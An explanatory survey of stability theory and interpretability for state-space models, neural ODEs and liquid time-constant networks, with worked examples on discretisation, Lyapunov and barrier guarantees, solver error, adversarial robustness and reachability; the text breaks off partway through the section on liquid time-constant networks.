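# Stability analysis and interpretability of state-space and continuous-time neural networks

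## Networks defined by how a state changes over time

State-space and continuous-time neural networks process a sequence by keeping an internal state and updating it according to an explicit equation. The sequence may be sensor readings, audio samples or the tokens (words and word fragments) of a text. The state, usually called the hidden state and written h, is a vector that the network carries from one moment or token to the next. Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger (2024), in *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, describe it as storing whatever is relevant in the current and previous inputs.

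Control engineers used such equations long before machine learning researchers did. Li (2026), in *State-Space Modelling and Analysis*, dates the rise of state-space methods to the years after the Second World War, especially the 1960s. Control theorists have since proved many theorems about when a state settles, stays within limits or grows without bound. Some of those theorems might apply to a neural network written in the same form. An explicit equation might also make the network easier to interpret, that is, to explain what its internal values represent and cause.

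The general equation is

dh/dt = f(h, u)

where u is the input and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The main families differ in what they allow f to be, as Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, set out. In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), f is a neural network of almost any form. In a liquid time-constant network, the speed at which each unit responds depends on the input. State-space models (SSMs) restrict f to a linear function of the state. In the simplest case the matrices never change, which makes the system linear time-invariant (LTI):

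dh/dt = Ah + Bu, y = Ch

Here A determines how the state evolves by itself, B maps the input into the state, and C maps the state to the output y. The SSM S4 (2021) has this form. Mamba (2023) is a selective SSM, in which some quantities in the recurrence depend on the current token.

Engineers often get the linear equation by approximating a nonlinear one. Li computes A and B as the derivatives of f with respect to state and input at an operating point, usually an equilibrium, so the linear model is accurate only near that point. An S4 layer doesn't need this approximation because its state equation is linear everywhere and the nonlinear operations are applied outside it.

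### From an equation to a recurrence

One of Li's vehicle models contains an equation small enough to work through by hand. The steering angle moves towards the commanded angle at a rate equal to the remaining difference divided by a time constant. With a time constant of 1, and with h for the angle and u for the command, the equation becomes

dh/dt = −h + u, y = h

This is the linear form with A = −1 and B = C = 1. With zero input, h decays as exp(−t), so about 5% of its starting value remains after three time constants, a rule of thumb in University of Illinois lecture notes.

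A computer receives samples or tokens one at a time, so it needs a rule for going from one to the next. Zero-order hold supplies one by assuming that the input stays constant during each step of length Δ. Solving the equation exactly over one such step gives, in the form that *From Layers to States* (2025) uses,

h_k = Ā h_(k−1) + B̄ u_k, with Ā = exp(ΔA) and B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I)ΔB

where I is the identity matrix. Ā is the transition matrix, and Δ is the step size. For the steering example with Δ = 0.1, Ā = exp(−0.1), about 0.905, and B̄ = 1 − 0.905 = 0.095. Each step keeps 90.5% of the old state and adds 9.5% of the new input. Starting from zero with a constant input of 1, the state reads 0.095, then 0.181, then 0.259, and reaches 0.632 at the tenth step. The differential equation gives the same values at those moments.

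Besides zero-order hold, *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) lists the Euler and bilinear methods. The choice of method can determine whether the recurrence is stable. Euler's method replaces exp(−Δ) with 1 − Δ. At Δ = 0.1 this gives 0.9, close to the exact value of 0.905. At Δ = 2.5 it gives −1.5, so the state flips sign and grows by half at every step, although the solution of the underlying equation decays. Zero-order hold gives 0.082 at Δ = 2.5, and its factor lies between 0 and 1 for any positive Δ.

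The step size Δ also controls memory. With Δ = 2, the example system keeps only 13.5% of its old state and takes 86.5% of the new input. In a model that computes Δ from the current token, as Mamba does, that token therefore determines how much of the old state the model keeps.

Most SSMs use a diagonal A, so they act as many separate scalar systems, each with its own decay rate. These rates may be complex numbers, which lets a component oscillate as it decays. Amo Alonso and colleagues explain that long memory requires the eigenvalues of Ā, which are its diagonal entries in this case, to have magnitudes very close to 1 without exceeding it. With a factor of 0.905 per token, less than one part in 20,000 of a value remains after 100 tokens. To keep half of a value for 1,000 tokens, the factor must be about 0.9993. Models with useful memory therefore operate closer to instability, and a proof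 that relies on fast decay may not apply to the models people want to use.

### What "stable" can mean

Control theory has several definitions of stability. The table applies the ones that matter most for these networks to dh/dt = −h + u.

| Notion | Question | Answer for the scalar system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lyapunov function: an energy-like function of the state that decreases along every trajectory | Does the state settle when there is no input? | Yes. V = h² works, since dV/dt = −2V |
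| Lyapunov exponent: the long-run average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate or approach | How fast does a tiny difference grow or shrink? | It shrinks at rate 1, so the exponent is −1 per unit of time, or −0.1 per token at Δ = 0.1 |
| Bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability | From a zero start, do bounded inputs always produce bounded outputs? | Yes. Inputs no larger than 1 in size give outputs no larger than 1 |
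| Input-to-state stability (ISS) | How large can the state become, given its start and its input? | At most exp(−t) times the starting size, plus the largest input size |
| Contraction | Do two trajectories with the same input approach each other exponentially? | Yes. The gap shrinks as exp(−t) |
| Forward invariance | Is there a set that the state never leaves once inside? | Yes. The interval from −1 to 1, for inputs in that same interval |

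The scalar system passes every test, so it hides how far apart the notions are. Small changes to the equation separate them.

Without the decay term, the equation becomes dh/dt = u. Two trajectories with the same input then stay a constant distance apart, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero. But a constant input of 1 makes the state grow without limit, so a nonpositive exponent does not guarantee a bounded state. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a similar example with an oscillator. Its response to a single impulse stays bounded, but the total size of that response over time is infinite, and BIBO stability requires it to be finite.

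A test for BIBO stability can also miss internal instability, because the definition concerns outputs and assumes a zero start. Columbia University's *BIBO Stability* gives a two-dimensional system with eigenvalues +1 and −1 whose input-output behaviour is identical to that of the scalar example. One combination of the state variables grows as exp(t), but the input never excites it, so the output shows no sign of instability when the state starts at exactly zero. However, a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ in that combination grows to about 5 after 20 units of time, which is 200 tokens at Δ = 0.1.

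A linear system that decays without input is ISS. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the explicit bound, a fading term for the starting state plus a constant times the largest input, and the last column of the table shows its scalar case. A nonlinear system can decay without input and still not be ISS. Sontag (2021), *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives the example dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u. With u = 0 this is the decaying scalar system again, but with u held at 1 the right-hand side is positive for every x, and a state that starts at zero reaches infinity after about 2.4 units of time. This matters for networks whose input changes the dynamics as well as driving them. ISS is still useful for deep networks because a chain of ISS systems, each feeding the next, is also ISS.

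Contraction does not imply boundedness. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, consider dx/dt = −x + exp(t). Any two solutions approach each other at rate 1, but both grow without limit because the input does. Contraction ensures that the starting state eventually stops mattering, and it limits the effect of disturbances. In this system, if a disturbance never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, the disturbed trajectory ends up no more than 0.01 from the undisturbed one.

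A certificate is a proved bound on a trained model's behaviour for every input in a stated set. For the discretised scalar system, "if the start and all inputs lie between −1 and 1, so does every later state" is a certificate, and it follows from 0.905 + 0.095 = 1. Testing the system on a million random sequences without finding a violation would support the same statement but not prove it. The certificate covers only the stated set of inputs, and with inputs of up to 2, the state can leave the interval.

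### Fixed memory, and ways to look inside

Most large language models are transformers, which store the past differently. In each attention layer, a transformer keeps two vectors for every past token: a key, which the layer compares with a query computed from the current token, and a value, which it adds to its output in proportion to the match. In the plain design, a layer 1,024 numbers wide that has processed 100,000 tokens holds about 205 million numbers in keys and values. An SSM layer of the same width with 16 state numbers per channel holds 16,384, whether it has processed ten tokens or a million. Amo Alonso and colleagues put the contrast in terms of input: a transformer needs the complete sequence for every new output, while an SSM needs only the latest input and its state. (Storing keys and values saves a transformer from recomputing them, but it still has to consult them all.)

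Compressing the input history into a state loses information. The scalar state is a weighted sum of all past inputs, with weights 0.095, 0.086, 0.078 and so on, from newest to oldest. An input of 1 ten tokens ago and an input of 0.37 now contribute the same amount to h, so they cannot be distinguished from h alone. A state with many components and different decay rates can separate more histories, but its size still limits how many. The compression also makes interpretation harder. Keys and values remain attached to particular tokens, so a researcher can at least see which earlier positions an attention layer drew on, whereas a recurrent state mixes the positions together.

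Researchers developed most current interpretability methods on transformers, and a few basic ones recur in this subject. The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer of a transformer or Mamba model adds its output, and researchers usually look there for information passing between layers. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property of the text, such as its language, from a network's internal values. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, though the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the network uses such information by replacing an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on a different input and checking whether the output changes. A steering vector is a direction added to the internal values to push the model's behaviour one way, for example towards refusing a request.

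Researchers can also apply these operations to an SSM's hidden state. Stability analysis of the transition matrix then predicts how long an intervention on the state will last, at least in a layer whose matrices are fixed. In the scalar example, adding 1 to h raises it by 0.905 one token later and by 0.37 ten tokens later.

### Four claims under the name of safety

Papers on these networks use the words "safe", "robust" and "stable" for claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the numbers stay finite, so nothing overflows and the state doesn't explode on a long input. Stability theorems address this directly through ISS or BIBO bounds, but the rest of the layer also affects whether the numbers stay finite. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) tracks how fast a Mamba block's output can grow with its input. The decay in the recurrence adds nothing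 to the growth if the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts and Δ is not negative. But the block multiplies several factors computed from the same input, so the bound grows as the fifth power of the input's size. Doubling a very large input could then multiply the output by as much as 32. Normalising the input to a standard size before it enters the block removes that growth.

A stronger claim is that small changes to the input have small effects. Contraction and related perturbation bounds address this claim, but what they establish depends on what each theorem holds fixed. According to *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models at Every* (2026), the best-known exponent result for Mamba, by Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, keeps the step size and the input and output matrices at their nominal values. In a running Mamba model, changing a token changes all of them.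 A more stable state also does not necessarily lead to better predictions. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026) added a stability penalty to the training of a Mamba-based forecaster. Its internal stability measures improved under corrupted inputs, but the penalty alone did not reduce its forecasting error on them. It is also unclear what should count as a small change in language, since inserting "not" into an instruction adds one token but reverses the meaning.

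For robots and vehicles, safety usually means that a controlled machine stays in a safe region, such as a car in its lane. This requires forward invariance for the machine and the network together, so the network's own stability is not enough. In Li's steering model, suppose the steering angle settles at three degrees in a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, moving at 5 metres per second. Three seconds later the car is about two metres to the side and has left its lane, even though the steering state was stable throughout.

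Feedback can also destabilise parts that are stable alone. Let the network follow dh/dt = −h + 2p and the machine dp/dt = −p + 2h, where p is the machine's state. Each decays without input, yet their sum grows as exp(t). Sontag's account of ISS includes small-gain conditions that rule this out when each part responds weakly enough to the other, but checking them requires a model of the machine. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) places Mamba inside a controller that repeatedly predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best one. The stability result that is meant to apply to this controller also assumes a limit on how sharply both the predictor and the real system respond to changes, as well as a bound on the prediction error, but the full proof is left to future work.

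The last claim is that a language model behaves acceptably, meaning that it does not help with an attack, deceive its user or act outside its instructions. No stability theorem addresses this directly. A model that answered every prompt with the same working recipe for a poison would have bounded outputs that no change to the prompt could affect. Proving acceptable behaviour through forward invariance would require specifying which hidden states lead to acceptable text, which is the hard part. Probes and activation patching help with this more directly, since they test what a state represents and what it causes, but they provide evidence about the inputs a researcher has tried, not a proof for all inputs.

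## Neural ODEs and guarantees built into the equation, from 2018

Neural ODEs grew out of the residual network, a deep architecture common in image recognition, in which each layer adds a correction to the state it receives:

h_(k+1) = h_k + f(h_k, θ_k)

Here θ_k stands for the weights of layer k. The update is one step of Euler's method with a step of 1. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, let the layers multiply and the steps shrink. In the limit the stack of layers becomes a differential equation:

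dh/dt = f(h, t, θ)

The network's input is h(0) and its output is h(T), the state at a fixed end time T, with no discrete layers in between. A general-purpose ODE solver computes h(T), evaluating f at as many points as necessary to keep its estimated error below a user-chosen tolerance. A looser tolerance saves computation but makes the solution less accurate.

Chen and colleagues replaced six residual blocks in a small network with such an equation and trained it to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). It misclassified 0.42% of test images, against 0.41% for the residual network, and had 0.22 million weights instead of 0.60 million. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) reported that neural ODEs could not then compete with residual networks on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs that are harder to classify. Earlier attempts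 on ImageNet had only matched ResNet-18, a small residual network.

### Training through a solver

Training needs the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weights. The direct way is to store every intermediate value of the solver and differentiate through all its operations, so memory use grows with the number of evaluations. Chen and colleagues used the adjoint method from optimal control instead. The adjoint a(t) = ∂L/∂h(t) measures how sensitive the loss is to the state at time t, and it obeys its own differential equation:

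da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂h

The forward pass keeps only h(T). From there the solver runs backwards to time 0, recomputing h and solving for a as it goes, and it accumulates the gradient for the weights along the way:

dL/dθ = ∫₀ᵀ aᵀ (∂f/∂θ) dt

For the scalar system dh/dt = −h, the adjoint equation is da/dt = a, so a(0) = exp(−T) a(T). A small change to the input therefore changes the output by exp(−T) times as much.

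The adjoint method can save a lot of memory. On a simulated spring system with 100 nodes, *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) reports peak GPU memory of 1,879 MiB for the adjoint method and 15,954 MiB for direct differentiation. The adjoint method was slower, taking 5.4 seconds per pass through the data instead of 3.5. The number of evaluations of f in the backward pass varies a lot. In one configuration of the spring system, the backward pass took 224 evaluations and the forward pass took 74. Chen and colleagues reported that the backward pass needed half as many evaluations as the forward pass, but in 2026 Vanni and colleagues traced that figure to a logging bug. The corrected ratio is about 0.8.

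Stability can make it inaccurate to recompute states backwards, because a system that contracts when it runs forwards expands when it runs backwards. If the solver recomputes dh/dt = −h from its final state, any error grows exponentially. Chen and colleagues knew of this risk and suggested storing some intermediate states, though they did not find it a problem in practice. *Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* (2025) reports a serious failure in modelling the voltage spikes of nerve cells, which are stiff, meaning that very fast and slow changes occur together. When the model recomputed its trajectory backwards during training, it produced no valid spikes after the first cycle, and its voltage error rose to 23 millivolts. An adjoint that interpolates the forward trajectory avoided the failure with the same architecture and solver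 settings. So anyone who builds strong contraction into a network should avoid reconstructing its states backwards.

### Continuous depth and continuous time

In the digit classifier, the image enters once, as h(0), and t measures depth in the network rather than real time. Chen and colleagues also built a latent ODE, in which t is real time. An encoder network estimates an initial state from the observations, and the solver computes the state at any requested time. This suits data with irregular gaps, such as medical records. On noisy spirals with only 30 of 100 points observed, the latent ODE's prediction error was 0.164, compared with 0.394 for an ordinary recurrent network. With all 100 points observed, the errors were closer, at 0.135 and 0.181.

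A latent ODE uses observations only to set its initial state. For data to drive the state continuously, a model needs an input u(t) that is also defined between observations. Razzaq and colleagues describe the neural controlled differential equation as one way to do this, since it builds the path of the input into the dynamics.

Continuous-depth classifiers and models of physical processes need different kinds of stability. A continuous-depth classifier receives no input after time 0 and stops at T, so BIBO stability and ISS have little bearing on it. The relevant measure is how far h(T) moves when h(0) changes slightly. Convergence to a single equilibrium would harm the classifier, because with enough depth every image would end in the same state. The same convergence can be appropriate in a model of a physical process that comes to rest.

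### Why trajectories cannot cross

A differential equation has one solution through each starting state if f is Lipschitz in h, meaning that the rate at which f changes with h is bounded. Chen and colleagues note that networks with finite weights and tanh or ReLU units meet this condition. Two trajectories with different starts therefore never reach the same state at the same time. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) proves this by contradiction. If two such trajectories met, solving the equation backwards from the meeting point would give only one solution, so both must have had the same start.

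The network is therefore invertible, and in exact arithmetic one can recover the input from the output. This also limits what the network can compute. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives an example with three points on a line, at −1, 0 and ½. A neural ODE followed by a linear classifier must put the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. The classifier needs both outer points on the same side of the middle one, so one of them would have to pass through it, which is impossible however wide the network is or however long it trains.

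Augmentation solves the problem by adding coordinates to the state. Suppose the three points get a second coordinate z that starts at 0, with dz/dt = |h| and dh/dt = 0. After one unit of time, z is 1, 0 and ½, and a threshold at ¼ separates the classes without any trajectories crossing. The added coordinates leave more to explain when interpreting the state.

### Subtracting the part that would prevent stability

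Checking a trained network for stability is hard because someone has to find a Lyapunov function for it. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, avoided the search by learning the dynamics and the Lyapunov function together. One network proposes a rate of change f̂(h). A second network computes V(h). The model then uses

f(h) = f̂(h) − ∇V(h) · max(0, ∇V(h)ᵀ f̂(h) + αV(h)) / ‖∇V(h)‖²

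The term ∇V(h)ᵀ f̂(h) is the rate at which V would change if the state followed f̂. If V would already fall at a rate of at least αV, the maximum is zero and f equals f̂. Otherwise, the formula subtracts from f̂ just enough in the direction of V's steepest increase to make V fall at a rate of exactly αV.

Suppose the state h has two components, V = ‖h‖², α = 1, and the proposed rate at h = (1, 0) is f̂ = (1, 3). Then V = 1 and ∇V = (2, 0), so V would rise at rate 2. The maximum in the formula is 2 + 1 = 3, so the correction subtracts (2, 0) · 3/4 = (1.5, 0), giving a rate of (−0.5, 3). V now falls at rate 1. The sideways component is still 3, so the state can still rotate as it approaches equilibrium.

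If V had a second minimum away from the origin, ∇V would vanish there and the formula would divide by zero. Manek and Kolter therefore used an input-convex network g, whose weights and activations keep it convex, and set V(h) = σ(g(h) − g(0)) + ε‖h‖², where σ is a smoothed ReLU and ε a small positive constant. Every trajectory then satisfies V(h(t)) ≤ V(h(0)) exp(−αt), so the state converges exponentially to the origin. This bound holds for any finite weights, including random ones before training. Earlier work had used a penalty in the loss to encourage V to decrease, but the penalty applies only at the points in the training set.

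Manek and Kolter tested the model on damped pendulums with up to eight links. Over 1,000 time steps, an unconstrained network's error kept growing, while the stable model's error rose, then fell as both the real and predicted pendulums came to rest. They also generated video textures, which are short repeating scenes, from a state with 320 numbers. The unconstrained dynamics soon diverged and left a static image, while the stable dynamics kept producing realistic frames.

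The guarantee suits a damped pendulum because friction brings it to rest. It does not suit a system with two resting positions, which cannot converge to one point from every starting state, or a steady oscillation, which never converges to a point. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) starts from the same projection and replaces the single equilibrium with an invariant set. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) adds a controller and learns it jointly with the dynamics and V, so that the model is stable under that controller. In all these cases the theorem covers only the learned equation, so Manek and Kolter's model would predict that a real pendulum comes to rest even if a motor kept pumping energy into it.

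### Keeping the state inside a set

Often nobody needs the state to converge, as long as it stays out of certain regions. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, wrote such a requirement as b(h) ≥ 0, where the function b is positive inside the permitted set and zero on its boundary. Their barrier condition is

(∂b/∂h) f(h) + α(b(h)) ≥ 0

where α is now a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which b changes. On the boundary α is zero, so b may not decrease, and by a theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942 the state cannot leave. Inside the set b may decrease, but more slowly as the boundary gets closer. To keep a scalar state at or below 1, one can take b = 1 − h and α(b) = 2b. The condition then limits dh/dt to 2(1 − h), which is 1 at h = 0.5, 0.2 at h = 0.9 and zero at the limit itself.

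Manek and Kolter correct the output of f̂, whereas Xiao and colleagues adjust some of the network's weights while it runs. At each solver step, they solve a small optimisation problem to find the weights closest to the trained ones that satisfy the condition. If the adjusted weights belong to a linear output layer, the condition is linear in them and the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. Weights deeper in the network enter the condition nonlinearly, so the method adds an auxiliary linear system that changes them over time and uses the quadratic program to compute that system's input. Solving time grows with the cube of the number of adjustable weights.

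In one experiment, the network had to follow a spiral while avoiding marked regions. The plain neural ODE entered them, with a worst value of b of −0.031. Adjusting six output-layer weights kept b at or above 0.0002 and reduced the prediction error from 0.510 to 0.441, but raised the running time from 0.003 to 0.007. Adjusting 100 weights in a hidden layer reduced the error to 0.391, but raised the running time to 0.057, 19 times that of the plain model. The method also met every limit on two simulated robots, a two-legged one and a running one, each with a 17-number state and 34 limits on its range. Its error on the running robot was 2.13, against 2.17 for the unconstrained network.

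The driving experiment is closest to a safety application. A neural ODE used lidar readings to steer a car past another moving vehicle, and Xiao and colleagues tested it in 100 cases with noisy lidar. They compared it with two filters, which correct a controller's commands using their own barrier conditions. One filter, BarrierNet, learns its settings during training.

| Method | Trajectory error | Safety measure (negative means a violation) | Conservativeness (how far the car stays from the limit) |
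| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain neural ODE | 0.46 | −17.26 | −13.1 |
| Fixed safety filter | 0.96 | 24.60 | 27.69 |
| BarrierNet | 0.34 | 7.69 | 8.51 |
| Invariance method | 0.36 | 1.83 | 1.97 |

The fixed filter kept the largest margin and followed the intended path worst. The invariance method stayed safe with the least unnecessary distance, although BarrierNet tracked the path slightly better. Xiao and colleagues use the car's equations of motion to translate the requirement on the car into one on the network's state, so the guarantee holds for the real car only if those equations are accurate. The user must also be able to write the requirement as a formula.

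### The exact flow and the computed one

Both guarantees apply to the exact solution of the differential equation, but a solver only approximates that solution. In the example with h = (1, 0) and corrected rate (−0.5, 3), the exact solution reduces V to at most 0.82 after 0.2 units of time. One Euler step of that length gives (0.9, 0.6), where V is 1.17. From this starting point, any Euler step longer than about 0.108 increases V.

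The barrier condition has the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues' theorem requires the condition to hold at every instant, but their algorithm enforces it only once per solver step. They show that their method keeps the state within its limits between data samples, unlike a competing method, but the condition can still fail between solver steps. For example, suppose a scalar state h must stay at or below 1, and the condition is dh/dt ≤ 2(1 − h). At h = 0 the condition allows a speed of 2, and holding that speed for a step of 0.6 time units takes the state to 1.2. A margin as small as the 0.0002 in the spiral experiment leaves little room for solver error.

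Training can widen the gap between the computed and exact solutions, because it optimises whatever the solver computes. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained neural ODEs with different solver step sizes, then tested them with more accurate solvers (*When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, later retitled *ResNet After All?*). If a network represents a differential equation, a more accurate solver should not reduce its accuracy. But networks trained with coarse steps became much less accurate when tested this way. The computed trajectories also crossed, which exact solutions cannot do.

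The three points at −1, 0 and ½ show why training might favour this. Let f(h) = |h| − h. A single Euler step of length 1 turns h into |h|, so the points move to 1, 0 and ½, and a threshold separates the classes perfectly. With two steps of ½, the point at −1 lands on 0, where no classifier can tell it from the middle point. The exact flow takes it to −0.135, still to the left of the middle point. The one-step network separates the classes because it does not follow the exact flow, which cannot separate them.

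For each dataset, Ott and colleagues found a critical step size below which the choice of solver stopped mattering. Reaching it took 9 to 16 evaluations of f on MNIST and 17 to 33 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Their training algorithm repeats the test every 50 iterations, comparing accuracy under the training solver with accuracy under a better one, and shortens the step if accuracy drops. On CIFAR-10 it reached 55.0% accuracy with about 22 evaluations on average, close to the 54.7% from an exhaustive search over step sizes. Passing this test is good evidence that the network behaves like an ODE on the data tried, but it does not bound the solver's error on other inputs.

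Ott and colleagues also generated data from a known equation, in which a particle with friction rolls into one of three valleys and the valley determines its class. The true dynamics have an attracting point in each valley. The trained neural ODE classified well, but its equation had no such points and instead pushed the classes towards different regions. Even with the whole learned equation available, a researcher who read it as an account of the particle's motion would have got the mechanism wrong.

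One way to close the gap is to prove stability for the step the computer executes. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) does this for models of the form h_(k+1) = f(h_k), again with a learned Lyapunov function, and obtains global exponential stability without a solver. Linear state-space layers avoid most of the problem by using zero-order hold.

### Robustness or hidden gradients

Stability suggested a defence against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. Yan and colleagues reported in 2020 that neural ODEs resisted certain perturbations better than convolutional networks did, without any special training. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, took the idea further with SONet, whose blocks are stable by design. Each block has two groups of variables,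 x and z:

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz), dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

Here σ is an increasing activation function and γ is a small damping constant. Without them, the matrix W − Wᵀ would rotate the state without changing its length, so a perturbation could not grow.

Such a block appeared to make a network much more robust to attack. Huang and colleagues replaced only the first layer of a residual network with one and trained the network normally on CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 91.57% of clean images, and 62.35% after a 20-step PGD attack, which follows the gradient of the loss to find a harmful change. The attack could alter each pixel by up to 0.031, about eight brightness levels out of 256. A residual network trained on attacked images with a method called TRADES correctly classified 76.29% of clean images and 45.24% of attacked ones.

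Huang and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness came from the solver. An adaptive solver chooses its own step lengths, and with a loose error tolerance this distorts the gradient that PGD follows, so the attack fails even if harmful images lie close by. Two other attacks, CW and SPSA, avoided this problem. CW uses a loss with more reliable gradients, and SPSA estimates a direction from the network's outputs instead of using gradients. The 62.35% is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy against a capable attacker, and the true figure may be much lower.

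The stability theorem did not rule this out. It guarantees that sufficiently small input changes keep the change in a block's output within any chosen bound, but it gives no size for those input changes that could be compared with 0.031. The proof also has a weak point, because it infers stability from the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of f at each state. Negative real parts guarantee stability in a linear system with a fixed matrix. In a nonlinear block, the matrix changes along the trajectory, and two trajectories can separate even if the eigenvalues have negative real parts at every moment.

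### Enclosing every trajectory

Attacks can find failures but cannot prove that none exist. Reachability analysis can, by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. If that set stays clear of the unsafe region, it certifies that the system is safe from those starts. The difficulty is keeping the computed set small enough to be useful. For dh/dt = f(h) = −h, a method that uses only the fact that f changes no faster than h must allow for growth by a factor of exp(t). After ten units of time, a starting ball of radius 0.01 would have a computed radius of 220, while its true radius would be about 0.0000005. A method that takes into account that trajectories contract gets the true radius.

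*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early attempts to pass networks to existing reachability tools often suffered from this kind of over-approximation. General packages such as CORA and JuliaReach have since added algorithms for neural networks, and NNV handles feedforward and convolutional networks with several kinds of activation. In 2020, Gruenbacher and colleagues proposed stochastic reachability for neural ODEs, accepting a weaker guarantee so that the method could scale. Their later tool GoTube uses this approach to compute a tube that contains the trajectories with a chosen probability. The tube is not a strict certificate, because there is still a small chance that some trajectory lies outside it.

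Verification also has limits that better software cannot remove. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is hard even for neural ODEs with only five state variables. The problem is to decide whether the trajectory, as computed by a particular numerical scheme, enters a target region within a given number of steps. This is NP-complete when running time is measured against the number of steps, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. It is harder still (NEXP-complete) when running time is measured against the number of digits in the step limit written in binary, since 20 digits can represent a million steps. Without a step limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every network. These results are for piecewise-linear networks, and the case of smooth activations such as tanh remains open.

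These are worst cases, and they depend on networks that simulate a general-purpose computer. A network that provably contracts cannot do this forever, because the computer's input would have to be stored in the network's starting state, which eventually stops mattering. Manek and Kolter's guarantee covered a state of 320 numbers without any search, since the projection makes the proof the same at every size. Building a property in scales far better than checking for it afterwards, provided the designer knows in advance which property is needed.

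The strongest recent work tries to use verification during training. Xiao and colleagues had noted that stochastic reachability gave guarantees only for already trained networks. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) makes the reachable set differentiable. It encloses trajectories with Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that bounds the remaining error, and runs many of these computations in parallel. Training can then adjust a network's weights to shrink the set or move it away from unsafe states. A robot's planner can use the same bounds to compare possible actions and refine them by gradient descent while the robot operates. These bounds cover only the learned model, so protecting the robot also requires a bound on the difference between the model and the robot.

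## Liquid time-constant networks and vehicle control, from 2020

A neural ODE needs extra machinery, such as a projection or a barrier condition, to keep its state within limits. Liquid time-constant (LTC) networks get a bounded state from the form of the equation itself. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, based that form loosely on nerve cells in small animals. A cell's voltage h leaks away at a constant rate, and its synapses pull it towards a level A with a strength f that depends on the input and on other cells:

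dh/dt = −h/τ + f(h, u)(A − h)

The constant τ sets the speed of the leak. A is a learned constant for each neuron, not the matrix A of a linear state-space model. Grouping the terms that contain h gives the usual form:

dh/dt = −[1/τ + f(h, u)]h + f(h, u)A

While f stays constant, h approaches a resting level at the rate 1/τ + f. The effective time constant is the inverse of that rate:

τ_sys = τ/(1 + τf)

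The input therefore changes both the neuron's speed and the level it approaches. The older continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) uses the equation dh/dt = −h/τ + f, in which the speed of the leak is fixed. Mamba's input-dependent step size later gave SSMs similar control over speed.

Suppose a neuron with τ = 10 seconds and A = 1 starts at zero, and f depends only on the input. A weak input with f = 0.1 gives a time constant of 5 seconds and a resting level of 0.5, so h reaches 0.09 after one second. A strong input with f = 0.9 gives a time constant of 1 second and a resting level of 0.9, so h reaches 0.57 in the same time. If the input then disappears and f drops to zero, h decays with a time constant of 10 seconds, much more slowly than it rose under the strong input.

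### What the bounds assume

Hasani and colleagues proved two theorems. The first limits the time constant. If W is the largest value f can reach, then

τ/(1 + τW) ≤ τ_sys ≤ τ

The proof substitutes the extreme values of f, zero and W, into the equation. With W = 1, the example neuron's time constant stays between 0.91 and 10 seconds for any input.

The second theorem limits the state. Each synapse can have its own level A, and the state stays between the smallest and largest of these levels, with zero included in the range:

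min(0, A_min) ≤ h ≤ max(0, A_max)

At the upper limit, the leak pulls h down or leaves it unchanged, and no synapse can pull it higher because no synapse has a higher level. The same is true in reverse at the lower limit. A state that starts between the limits therefore stays there, even if the inputs grow without bound. This property is called forward invariance. The input to an LTC neuron can amplify only the decay of the state, whereas in Sontag's example of a state that reaches infinity, the input amplified its growth.

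That last point depends on f never being negative. Both proofs assume positive weights and a sigmoid between 0 and 1, but the paper also allows other activation functions, such as tanh. With tanh, f can be −0.5. The example neuron then follows dh/dt = 0.4h − 0.5, which takes h from 0 to −67 in ten seconds. A ReLU keeps the bound on the state but removes the lower limit on the time constant, because f can be arbitrarily large.

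A bounded LTC network also does not necessarily contract. For example, a neuron can excite itself so that f is close to 0 when h is below 0.5 and close to 1 when h is above it. With τ = 10 and A = 1, the neuron can rest near 0 or near 0.91 under the same input, and trajectories that start on opposite sides of the threshold never meet. Such a neuron could store one bit of memory, but an early disturbance could also change its state permanently.

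The bound on the state survives the move from the exact solution to the computed one, provided the network uses the solver that Hasani and colleagues designed for it. Their fused solver takes f at the current state but applies the decay to the new one:

h(t + Δ) = [h(t) + ΔfA] / [1 + Δ(1/τ + f)]

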